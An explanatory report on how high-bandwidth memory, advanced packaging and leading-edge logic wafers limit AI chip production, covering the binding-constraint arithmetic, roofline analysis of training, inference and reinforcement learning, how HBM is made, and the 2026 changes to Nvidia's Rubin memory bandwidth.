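# High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as limits on frontier AI compute

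## The three inputs of an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. Data centre operators count a package of several pieces of silicon as one chip. One or more logic dies in the middle do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold data and feed it to the logic dies at high speed. A thin layer of very fine wiring underneath connects the two. Joining these parts in a factory is called advanced packaging.

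Logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging need different factories, and all three have been in tight supply since 2023. The input that runs out first limits how many AI chips can be made. Discussion of AI hardware often starts with the leading-edge fabs that make the logic dies. Whether memory and packaging deserve the same attention depends on which input is scarcest, and the answer has changed several times since 2023.

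### From wafer to finished package

Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 AI chips in 2024. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a chip like this is produced. Nvidia designs the chip, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge product, and sends the design files to a contract manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. After hundreds of such steps, the wafer carries transistors covered by layers of metal wiring.

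The fab processes the whole wafer at once, and one wafer holds dozens of usable AI dies. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Components* dataset is the most detailed public account of these inputs, estimates that 50–85% of dies typically work on the newest processes, with larger dies failing more often. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks.

Nvidia has to buy its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a separate company, which supplies it as finished stacks of memory dies with electrical connections running vertically through them. The stacks must arrive before packaging can begin, because they are attached during that step.

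TSMC then sets the logic die and six HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon wiring layer. Most versions of the H100 use only five of the six stacks. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* describes such a package layer by layer. Tiny metal contacts called microbumps join the die and stacks to the interposer, and larger bumps join the interposer to a substrate. Solder balls then connect the substrate to an ordinary circuit board. The substrate is needed because the board's wiring is far too coarse to connect directly to a chip's. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, and most leading AI chips go through it. The finished package goes through a final round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

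A packaging fault is expensive because it scraps good logic dies and memory along with the package. Epoch AI models the success rate of the more mature form of CoWoS at 95–99%. At 95%, making 100 working chips takes enough dies and memory for about 105.

Epoch AI also estimates how long before a chip's sale each input gets used:

| Input | Point at which Epoch AI counts it as used | Weeks before sale | Range |
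|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | the finished wafer leaves the fab | 10 | 8–14 |
| HBM | the stack enters packaging | 8 | 8–16 |
| Advanced packaging | the chip enters the packaging line | 8 | 6–10 |

The ten weeks don't include the time a wafer spends inside the fab. These are typical durations from industry sources, and they vary by chip and by quarter. Because of these delays, chip sales reflect input supply from some weeks earlier. In Epoch AI's model, chips sold in a given quarter drew about 77% of their logic wafers, and two-thirds of their memory and packaging, from the previous quarter's supply. A memory shortage in spring would therefore affect chip sales mostly in summer.

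The gap also means that half-built chips can pile up. By Epoch AI's count, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, had used logic wafers but no HBM or packaging capacity at the end of September 2025. Buyers also stockpile HBM. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI assumes that around half of the GPU portion was HBM bought ahead of need.

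### Who makes each input

The biggest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, depend on the same few companies for all three inputs. TSMC holds roughly 90% of the world's capacity for logic at 5 nm and below (Epoch AI uses a range of 85–95%), which includes the N5 and N3 process families used for the leading AI chips of 2024 and 2025. TSMC also essentially controls CoWoS capacity. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

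Logic and packaging are separate inputs, even though TSMC dominates both. The lines that print transistors cannot assemble packages, and TSMC budgets for the two separately. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief put the year's capital spending at $60–64 billion. Advanced logic processes take 70–80% of that, while packaging shares 10–20% with testing, mask making and other items. The split mostly reflects how much more a logic fab costs, rather than the relative importance of the two inputs.

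### The smallest input sets the output

An AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging, and extra supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The number of AI chips produced in any period therefore equals the smallest of the numbers that the logic supply, the HBM supply and packaging capacity would each allow.

Suppose a designer's chip needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, and suppose the month's supplies are as follows (all the quantities are invented):

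| Input | Supply in the month | Needed per chip | Chips this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 240,000 | 2 | 120,000 |
| HBM stacks | 720,000 | 8 | 90,000 |
| Packaging slots | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

The designer gets 90,000 chips and has 60,000 logic dies left in storage. Memory is the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise output if it alone increased. If the designer pays for 40,000 more logic dies, output stays at 90,000 and the number in storage grows to 100,000. Spending that money on memory instead would have produced more chips. With 80,000 more memory stacks, output rises to 100,000.

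Output stops there because packaging has also run out. Adding only memory or only packaging would not produce another chip. Reaching 110,000 chips takes both another 80,000 stacks and another 10,000 packaging slots. Under the definition above, no single input is the bottleneck, even though memory and packaging both limit output.

The same rule applies in reverse to restricting supply. In the original example, removing 10% of the logic dies would not reduce output, because the rest would still be enough for 108,000 chips. Removing 10% of the HBM would reduce output by 9,000 chips. The supply of logic dies would have to fall by more than a quarter before output fell.

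Stockpiles and design changes both loosen the rule in practice. A designer who bought memory early can, for a while, build more chips than current deliveries would allow. Designers can also change how much of each input a chip uses. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 GB of HBM and its later B300 carries 288 GB, so the same memory supply is enough for far fewer B300s. If the designer in the example had used six stacks per chip, there would have been enough memory for 120,000 chips, and packaging would have become the limit, at 100,000. However, more chips with less memory each would not obviously provide more useful computing power, and designers have been increasing the memory per chip.

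An input's cost also doesn't show whether it limits production. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers spent about $22 billion on chip components in 2024, only $4 billion of it on CoWoS packaging. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the major bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025.

On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst asked whether EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology from Intel, was a threat. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, replied that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the competition, saying other firms' packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers. A company seldom welcomes a competitor, and it makes sense here only if packaging was holding back demand for wafers, TSMC's main product. Wei had some reason to sound relaxed in front of investors, but a chief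 executive gains little by telling them that the company's own capacity is limiting its customers.

### Hard and soft constraints

Inputs also differ in what a buyer can do about a shortage. An input is a soft constraint if other industries use most of it, because an AI chip designer can outbid them for part of their share. If AI chips already use nearly all of it, little is left to bid away and more chips have to wait for new factories, so the input is a hard constraint.

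Epoch AI's explorer uses this distinction to separate logic from the other two inputs in 2024 and 2025. Leading-edge logic wafers also go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. In 2025 the four designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS supply but only about 12% of advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than the four combined. A 50% rise in AI chip output would have raised the designers' share of advanced logic from 12% to 18%, which would have been painful for phone makers but possible. It would also have required around 135% of the HBM supply.

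TSMC's capacity does not simply go to the highest bidder. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it, and described working with them to allocate wafers among different kinds of processor. Customers probably compete for capacity through larger and earlier commitments as much as through higher prices, and this takes time to work. TSMC can also add some N3 capacity without building a factory or taking wafers from a customer's rivals. It has been converting N5 equipment in Taiwan to make N3 wafers, which reduces N5 capacity.

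Wafer supply becomes a tighter limit as AI's share of the pool grows. In April 2026, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst told Wei that customers now named wafers as their biggest constraint. Wei answered that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, and that TSMC expected supply to stay very tight. The company was adding three N3 fabs. In October it added a fourth, according to the Chinese transcript that 张 published in *台积电法说会*, with production due to start at the four sites between the first half of 2027 and some time in 2028. Until then, extra N3 wafers for AI have to come from raising output at existing fabs or from other customers' allocations.

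### Why the order of counting matters

A forecaster who looked only at logic in the invented example would predict 120,000 chips and be a third too high. The mistake is natural because fab numbers are the easiest to find. TSMC reports its wafer revenue by process every quarter but does not disclose its packaging capacity, and memory makers do not consistently report HBM sales separately. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that a count of finished chips alone also cannot show which input is binding, because two chips can use memory, packaging and logic in very different proportions.

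Policymakers face the same difficulty. For example, US licensing policy for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China requires a showing that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Nobody can judge that without knowing which capacity is short and when.

Timing has become more important during 2026. In January, TSMC (2026) said cloud companies had told it that its silicon was the bottleneck and that it should not worry about power supply or anything else. In July, Wei described packaging as the limit on customers' growth. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that by September TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes and its CoWoS lines were all in short supply. All of this evidence comes from TSMC or its supply chain, and TSMC does not sell HBM. It is good evidence about logic and packaging but provides very little information about memory,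 which has to be tracked through other companies' figures.

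## Why training and running models need memory bandwidth

How much performance an AI chip would lose with less HBM depends on the workload. Some workloads keep the chip's arithmetic units busy while moving little data to or from memory, so they would run almost as fast with slower memory. Others leave more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for data.

### The roofline model

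Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, introduced a simple way to tell whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a program. Count the operations (single additions or multiplications) that the program performs for each byte it loads from memory. Its top speed is then:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Drawn as a graph, this is a slope that runs into a flat ceiling, hence the name.

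Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with 3.35 TB a second of memory bandwidth. The first figure assumes the chip can skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern. Most models don't fit that pattern, so the usable peak is half as high, about 989 trillion. Dividing that by the memory bandwidth shows that a program must do about 295 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to keep an H100 fully busy. A program that does 100 can use only about a third of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The threshold is a little lower in practice because H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their peak, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

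The threshold is so high because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), by Amir Gholami and colleagues, estimated that peak arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, found a smaller gap for Nvidia's GPUs between 2012 and 2022, when 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

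### Pretraining uses each byte many times

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The chips process the text in batches and adjust the model's weights, its billions of learned numbers, after each batch. Most of the arithmetic multiplies the batch by large matrices of weights. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition per weight, and a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes. Loading the weights once therefore allows about one operation per byte loaded for each token in the batch.

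A batch of 295 tokens is enough to keep an H100 busy, and pretraining batches are far larger. In the DeepMind textbook's example, 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens are spread over 128 chips, so each chip gets about 16,000 tokens. At that size, memory bandwidth rarely limits training speed.

The network between chips can also be a bottleneck. Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips have to split calculations and exchange partial results. In another of the textbook's examples, two of Google's TPUs split a matrix multiplication over a link that carries 45 GB a second each way. They spend longer communicating than calculating unless the vectors inside the model are more than about 8,800 numbers long. A bigger batch doesn't help, because the traffic grows along with the arithmetic.

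### Generating text reads everything again for each token

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip has to read every active weight from memory to produce one token, then read them all again for the next.

Producing one token with a model of 70 billion 8-bit weights requires reading 70 GB from memory, which takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic is two operations per byte, or 140 billion operations, which would take 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. The chip therefore runs at 0.7% of its peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed of generation, whereas doubling the number of arithmetic units would barely change it.

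Unlike in generation, the chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together, as in pretraining, so arithmetic usually limits speed for prompts of more than a few hundred tokens. Ma and Patterson note that operators often run prompt processing and generation on different servers for this reason.

Operators speed up generation by batching many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for each user. With 8-bit weights, a batch of around 150 users would bring this part of the work up to an H100's peak speed. Big services have enough traffic for this. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on a personal website, gives a rough estimate of 2,000 conversations as an economical batch for a rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the 2026 generation. Such a rack would handle about a thousandth of Google Gemini's traffic.

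Memory bandwidth limits how much throughput a chip gains from batching users together. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token, the chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache, which it must read for each new token. Users share the weights but each has a separate cache, so the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch size. The chip does about one operation per byte of cache it reads, however many users there are.

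How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates memory use and speed for Llama 2-13B, an older open model from Meta with 13 billion weights. In 16-bit form the weights take 26 GB. The cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, so the caches for four conversations take more memory than the weights. The table gives the theoretical speed on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, which together have about 137 GB of memory. The right-hand columns show the same model with its cache cut to a fifth of the size.

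| Conversations at once | Memory needed (GB) | Tokens per second | Memory needed, smaller cache (GB) | Tokens per second, smaller cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 201 | 27 | 240 |
| 16 | 133 | 788 | 47 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 455 | 923 | 112 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 1,634 | 964 | 348 | 4,529 |

With the full-size cache, the chips run out of memory beyond 16 conversations. Adding enough chips to hold 240 conversations would be a poor use of them, because 12 times the memory would produce only 22% more text than the original bandwidth allowed. These are theoretical maximums, and real systems fall short of them.

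Long outputs increase the need for memory bandwidth. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they generate more tokens per question and keep a larger cache in memory. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory now limits the speed of language models more than arithmetic does.

### Reinforcement learning moves training towards generation

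Generation matters for forecasting frontier training as well as for serving customers, because training now includes a lot of it. After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning (RL). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. During RL, the model writes many attempts at a task, a checker or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The updated model then writes a new set of attempts.

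Several groups have measured how much of an RL step goes on writing the attempts:

| Source | What the group trained | Share of step time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32-billion-weight models, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) |
| He and colleagues | the same, with answers of 32,000 tokens or longer | over 95% |
| *PEARL* | an 8-billion-weight model on software tasks | 82%, with four times as many GPUs as for the updates |
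| *CantoneseLLM v2* | two models of 8 and 30 billion weights, long answers | 81% and 87% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | a model on production-style prompts | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning |

The high figures come from *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), *PEARL* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026). *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports lower ones and attributes the difference to shorter answers. In the Cantonese project, generation took only 23–37% of the time in an earlier stage of RL that used less compute, which fits this explanation. The explanation also suggests that generation's share of the time rises during a run, because answers get longer as a model learns to reason. In the *History Rhymes* run, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

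*SortedRL* (2026) and He and colleagues both name memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed, but some generation time has other causes. GPUs that finish early wait for the longest answer in the batch. In one step that He and colleagues monitored, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. On software tasks, generation time also includes running the code. Better scheduling can recover some of this time without new hardware. Because no user is waiting for an answer during RL, developers can also use larger batches than a chatbot could, up to the limit the KV cache sets.

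There is little public evidence on how much of a frontier model's total training compute goes to RL. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that everything after pretraining took more compute than pretraining. Neither company gave totals, and Cursor's base model may well be smaller than the largest labs' models, which would make its pretraining compute easier to exceed. It would still be surprising if RL were a small part of training at the frontier in 2026.

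RL also takes more chip time per operation than pretraining. In its training cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak arithmetic speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because RL involves so much generation. At the midpoints of these assumed ranges, an RL stage with the same number of operations as pretraining would need twice the chip-hours. MatX's *Optimize for inference too, not just training FLOPs* (2025) gives a wider gap, with about 70% efficiency in training and 10% when running models, though MatX designs chips for language models and has an interest in making this claim.

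### Capacity is a separate requirement

A chip's memory must be large enough as well as fast, especially for training, which stores more than the weights. For Llama 2-13B, the DeepMind textbook estimates that training takes about 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimiser state (running statistics on each weight), and another 2.5 TB or so for the intermediate results used to calculate weight updates. Running the model requires only one copy of the weights and the KV caches.

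When each chip has more memory, each copy of a model needs fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 TB in 8-bit form. Storing the weights alone, without users' caches, takes 13 H100s with 80 GB each, but only four of the later B300s with 288 GB each. The extra H100s add memory bandwidth, but spreading a model across more chips also requires more messages between them, and Ma and Patterson argue that delays in these small, frequent messages slow generation.

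A model's key-value cache can need as much memory as the model itself. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a single attempt at a task in the model's RL training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Llama 2-13B's cache takes about 0.8 MB per token, so 100,000 tokens of context would take 82 GB, more than an H100 holds. Newer models use much smaller caches per token, partly because of this problem.

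### The H20 and the H100

Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under US export rules, with much less arithmetic speed than the H100 but slightly more memory and bandwidth. According to widely reported specifications, it performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 15% of the H100's speed. It has 96 GB of HBM and 4 TB a second of bandwidth, both about 20% more than the H100. A workload therefore needs to perform only 37 operations per byte transferred to or from memory to use the H20's full arithmetic speed, compared with 295 on the H100.

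The roofline formula gives the top speed of each chip, in trillions of operations a second:

| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one user, 8-bit weights) | 6.7 | 8 |
| 20 | 67 | 80 |
| 44 | 148 | 148 |
| 100 | 335 | 148 |
| 300 or more (pretraining) | 989 | 148 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 on work that needs fewer than 44 operations per byte moved to or from memory. For example, when Llama 2-13B handles eight conversations of 8,192 tokens each, which only just fit in an H100's memory, the H100 needs at least 24 milliseconds to produce the next token for all eight, and the H20 needs at least 20. The H100 is much faster at reading a new prompt of 8,192 tokens, taking about 0.2 seconds compared with about 1.4 for the H20.

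Analysts often add up different AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by arithmetic speed. By that measure, an H20 is equivalent to about 0.15 of an H100. That ratio is fair for pretraining, but it understates the H20's performance at generating text roughly eightfold. Reinforcement learning (RL) falls in between. *PEARL* describes a growing practice of generating attempts on one pool of GPUs and updating the weights on another, and a developer could put H20s in the first pool and stronger chips in the second. The H20 would be weaker on software tasks, where the model has to process long tool outputs as well as generate text.

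### How much designers can save

Software and new chip designs can reduce the need for bandwidth, in some cases by a lot.

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights halves the bytes the chip reads. On the TPU v5e, this cuts the batch needed to fully use the chip's arithmetic capacity from 240 tokens to 120. If the arithmetic also moves to 8 bits, the chip calculates twice as fast and the threshold returns to about 240. The chip then produces more text with the same memory bandwidth, but is still just as limited by it.

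Shrinking the KV cache helps more. In the textbook's Llama example, sharing cache entries between parts of the model cuts the cache to a fifth of its size, so the eight chips can hold 64 conversations instead of 16 and produce 3,757 tokens a second instead of 788. Meta used this technique in its later Llama models. Sparse attention reduces memory traffic further by reading only part of the cache for each token. If a model read 4,000 tokens out of a 100,000-token context, its cache traffic would fall 25-fold, not counting the traffic needed to choose which tokens to read. The cache for all 100,000 tokens would usually still have to stay in memory.

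Speculative decoding uses a method that needs little compute to guess several tokens ahead, then has the model check them all in one pass, so reading the weights and cache once can yield several tokens. He et al. found that it suits RL particularly well, because a model's attempts at a problem resemble its attempts from the previous round, and 75–95% of the tokens were reusable. With this and better scheduling, their RL system ran up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones.

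Mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has 256 experts to choose from. If each token uses eight, the chip reads only a thirty-second of the expert weights for a single user. But it also does a thirty-second of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all, so the operations per byte don't improve. Batching is also harder because tokens are spread across the experts. Each expert sees on average one token in 32, so an H100 with 8-bit weights would need a batch of about 4,700 tokens rather than 150 to stay busy. All the experts still have to fit in memory. Ma and Patterson count mixture-of-experts among the trends that increase the demand for memory.

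Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, built processors that did without HBM and kept the whole model in memory on the logic silicon. This memory is far faster than HBM but takes up a lot of space. Groq's original chip holds about 230 MB, so even Llama 2-13B in 8-bit form would need 57 chips. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew this approach and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

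Ma and Patterson favour stacking flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM. They estimate that one such stack could hold 512 GB and read data as fast as a comparable HBM4 stack, which holds 48 GB. Flash wears out with repeated writing, though, so it could store a model's weights but not a KV cache, which changes with every token, and the chip would still need DRAM beside it.

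## How HBM is made and why its supply grows slowly

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of every phone and computer. According to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the three HBM suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, also make more than 90% of the world's DRAM. They make HBM and ordinary DRAM partly in the same factories, so to produce more HBM they have to build new factories, which takes years, or make less ordinary DRAM.

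### Building a stack

HBM is fast because its connection to the logic die is very wide. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary PC memory module. A single DRAM die could not supply data fast enough to use all of them, so memory makers stack several dies and connect them vertically through the silicon.

The maker first builds memory cells on a 300 mm wafer, much as it does for ordinary DRAM. Partway through, machines etch thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper. These columns, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry data and power between the dies. They also take up area that could have held memory cells.

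The holes go only about 50 micrometres into a wafer 775 micrometres thick, so the maker glues the wafer face down to a stiff carrier and grinds away the back until the copper shows. The dies of a 12-high stack end up thinner than a human hair, and they bend and crack easily. They have to be this thin because the finished stack must sit level with the logic die, so that one cooler can lie flat on both. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, allows a height of about 720 micrometres for HBM3E and 775 for HBM4. A 12-high stack gets no more height than an 8-high one, so each die has to be thinner.

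After testing and cutting the wafer, the maker stacks the working dies on a base die. The base die passes signals between the DRAM dies and the logic die and contains circuits for testing the stack, but it stores no user data.

Tiny solder bumps join each die to the one below, and suppliers melt them in different ways. SK Hynix heats the whole stack so that all the solder melts at once, then fills the gaps with liquid resin, a method called mass reflow moulded underfill (MR-MUF). Samsung and Micron cover each die with a film and press it down with heat, one die at a time, a method called thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). SK Hynix's method is faster and its resin conducts heat better, but thin dies can warp in the oven. Pressing keeps the dies flat but can trap air in the film.

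Hybrid bonding, the likely next method, joins dies without solder by fusing their copper pads directly. The maker first polishes the dies almost perfectly flat. With no bumps between them, the dies sit closer together, which leaves room for more layers and lets heat escape more easily. However, one speck of dust can ruin a bond, so the method needs cleaner factories and new machines. Suppliers have been developing it for stacks of 16 or more dies, but the extra height that JEDEC allowed for HBM4 let them keep using solder for longer.

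### How small losses compound

One bad layer usually ruins the whole stack. If every layer has the same chance of success and failures are independent, then:

share of good stacks = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

At 99% per layer, 12 layers give 0.99^12, or about 89%.

| Success rate per layer | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
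| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

These figures are illustrative, since the suppliers don't publish their yields. The formula also slightly understates yields, because HBM has spare vias that can replace some faulty ones. But it shows why a new generation of taller stacks can start with poor yields even when each step works nearly every time. Each failure also wastes up to 12 good DRAM dies.

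Shorter stacks let a limited supply of DRAM equip more chips. With a 99% yield per layer, 1,200 DRAM dies make about 89 good 12-high stacks or 138 good 8-high stacks. A stack's bandwidth depends on its interface and hardly changes with height. If each chip uses a fixed number of stacks, switching from 12-high to 8-high could therefore equip 56% more chips with the same DRAM, each with the same bandwidth and a third less memory.

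Nvidia may be making this trade. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, described a move from 12-high to 8-high stacks for Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, the designs under test have as little as 192 GB, the capacity of eight 8-high stacks. In March 2026, analysts expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times Rubin's 288 GB. Nvidia has not confirmed either report.

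### Testing and qualification

The maker tests dies before stacking, then tests the finished stacks at high temperature and full speed. The maker can't ship the stacks in volume until the customer approves them. Nvidia, for example, mounts sample stacks in its own packages and checks their speed, heat and reliability. If a sample fails, the maker has to change the design or the process, make new wafers and try again, and each round takes months.

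Samsung announced a 12-high HBM3E stack in February 2024, but according to press reports the stack passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025. In the meantime, Samsung's HBM factories contributed little to the supply of Nvidia's chips. Total wafer capacity therefore overstates how much HBM a particular AI chip can use.

### What HBM4 changes

HBM4, which went into large-scale production in 2026, doubles the data lines per stack to 2,048. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims* gives the JEDEC speed as 8 Gb/s per line, which works out at about 2 TB/s per stack. HBM3E reaches at most about 1.2 TB/s.

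The base die also changes with HBM4. Memory makers used to produce base dies in their own DRAM fabs, which make slower transistors than logic fabs do. HBM4 has twice as many data lines to run, which makes a logic process more attractive. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, reportedly on an older 12 nm process, so they shouldn't take N3 wafers away from AI chips. Samsung uses its own foundry. Fusion Worldwide, a component distributor, says Samsung plans to focus in 2026 on a stable supply of these dies.

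This makes HBM supply depend partly on logic foundries. It may also have helped Samsung. Tom's Hardware gave the company a slight edge in qualifying for Rubin because its base die process is newer.

### Did Nvidia relax the speed for Rubin?

Nvidia wanted its Rubin chips to run HBM4 well above the JEDEC speed. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes this to competition from AMD, whose MI450 chip was going to have more memory bandwidth. Nvidia aimed for 22 TB/s per GPU. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*, so this target required about 10.7 Gb/s per line. All three suppliers had to rework their designs, and the samples SK Hynix and Samsung delivered in late 2025 were no longer good enough.

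SemiAnalysis predicted that the first Rubin shipments would reach only about 20 TB/s of bandwidth because suppliers were struggling. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* also linked a lower target to production limits. In October 2026, Nvidia cut the published figure to 19.2 TB/s by editing the specification sheet without an announcement (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*).

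| HBM4 speed | Gb/s per line | TB/s per stack | TB/s per Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's original target | 10.7 | 2.75 | 22 |
| Rubin, October 2026 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| JEDEC standard | 8 | 2.05 | 16.4 |
| Rubin in eight-GPU servers, October 2026 | 7.9 | 2.03 | 16.25 |

Nvidia has not said that memory supply was the reason it revised the figures. It described the old figures as preliminary targets and the new ones as what the system sustains in volume production, according to a statement quoted in Portuguese in TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink, the link between its GPUs, by 16.7%, which HBM cannot explain.

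The reports are still probably right about the memory. The new figure is close to what SemiAnalysis predicted from the suppliers' difficulties. The last row of the table also gives the reports some support. According to TecStudio, Nvidia cut the total memory bandwidth of its eight-GPU server from 176 to 130 TB/s, almost exactly what stacks running at the JEDEC speed would provide. Nvidia could therefore be using slower stacks there and saving the faster ones for its larger systems, although limits on power or cooling could also explain the difference.

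Lowering the speed requirement makes sense when memory is scarce, because some stacks that fail at 10.7 Gb/s pass at 9.4 Gb/s. Each GPU loses 12.7% of its bandwidth, but the total bandwidth Nvidia can ship rises if at least 15% more stacks become usable.

### The wafer trade ratio

HBM uses far more factory capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM, and analysts call the multiple the wafer trade ratio. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) estimated the ratio at roughly three, rising to nearly four with HBM4 and higher still with its successor, HBM4E.

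Stacking losses explain only a small part of this gap. At a 99% yield per layer, they raise the number of wafers needed for a 12-high stack by about 13%. Most of the gap must come from the dies themselves. An HBM die is larger than an ordinary die of the same capacity because it needs room for vias and for the extra circuits that move data in parallel. More HBM dies also fail at the high speeds customers require.

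Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month and switches 10,000 of them to HBM. It loses 10% of its ordinary output. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit, the factory gains HBM bits equal to 3.3% of its old output, so its total bit output falls by 6.7%. If HBM needs four times as many, the gain is 2.5% and the total falls by 7.5%.

The ratio also makes HBM's share of DRAM wafers much larger than its share of bits. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 imply that HBM makes up just under 9% of demand for DRAM bits. If supply matches that share, HBM takes 22% to 28% of DRAM wafers, depending on the ratio. Chiam and colleagues report that most of the growth in DRAM wafer capacity now goes into HBM.

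### When ordinary DRAM pays as well

HBM used to be more profitable, which gave suppliers a clear reason to switch lines to it. That reason weakened in 2026. The market research company IDC reported that DRAM prices had risen two- to threefold. HBM prices did not rise immediately because suppliers and customers had agreed on them in advance.

A rise in ordinary DRAM prices can quickly reverse the incentive to make HBM. Suppose a wafer holds 3,000 GB of ordinary DRAM or 1,000 GB of HBM, a trade ratio of three. At invented prices of $4 a gigabyte for ordinary DRAM and $16 for HBM, the ordinary wafer brings in $12,000 and the HBM wafer $16,000, a third more. If the price of ordinary DRAM doubles, its wafer brings in $24,000, and HBM has to sell for more than $24 a gigabyte to bring in more. At a trade ratio of four, it has to sell for more than $32. Stacking costs raise the threshold further.

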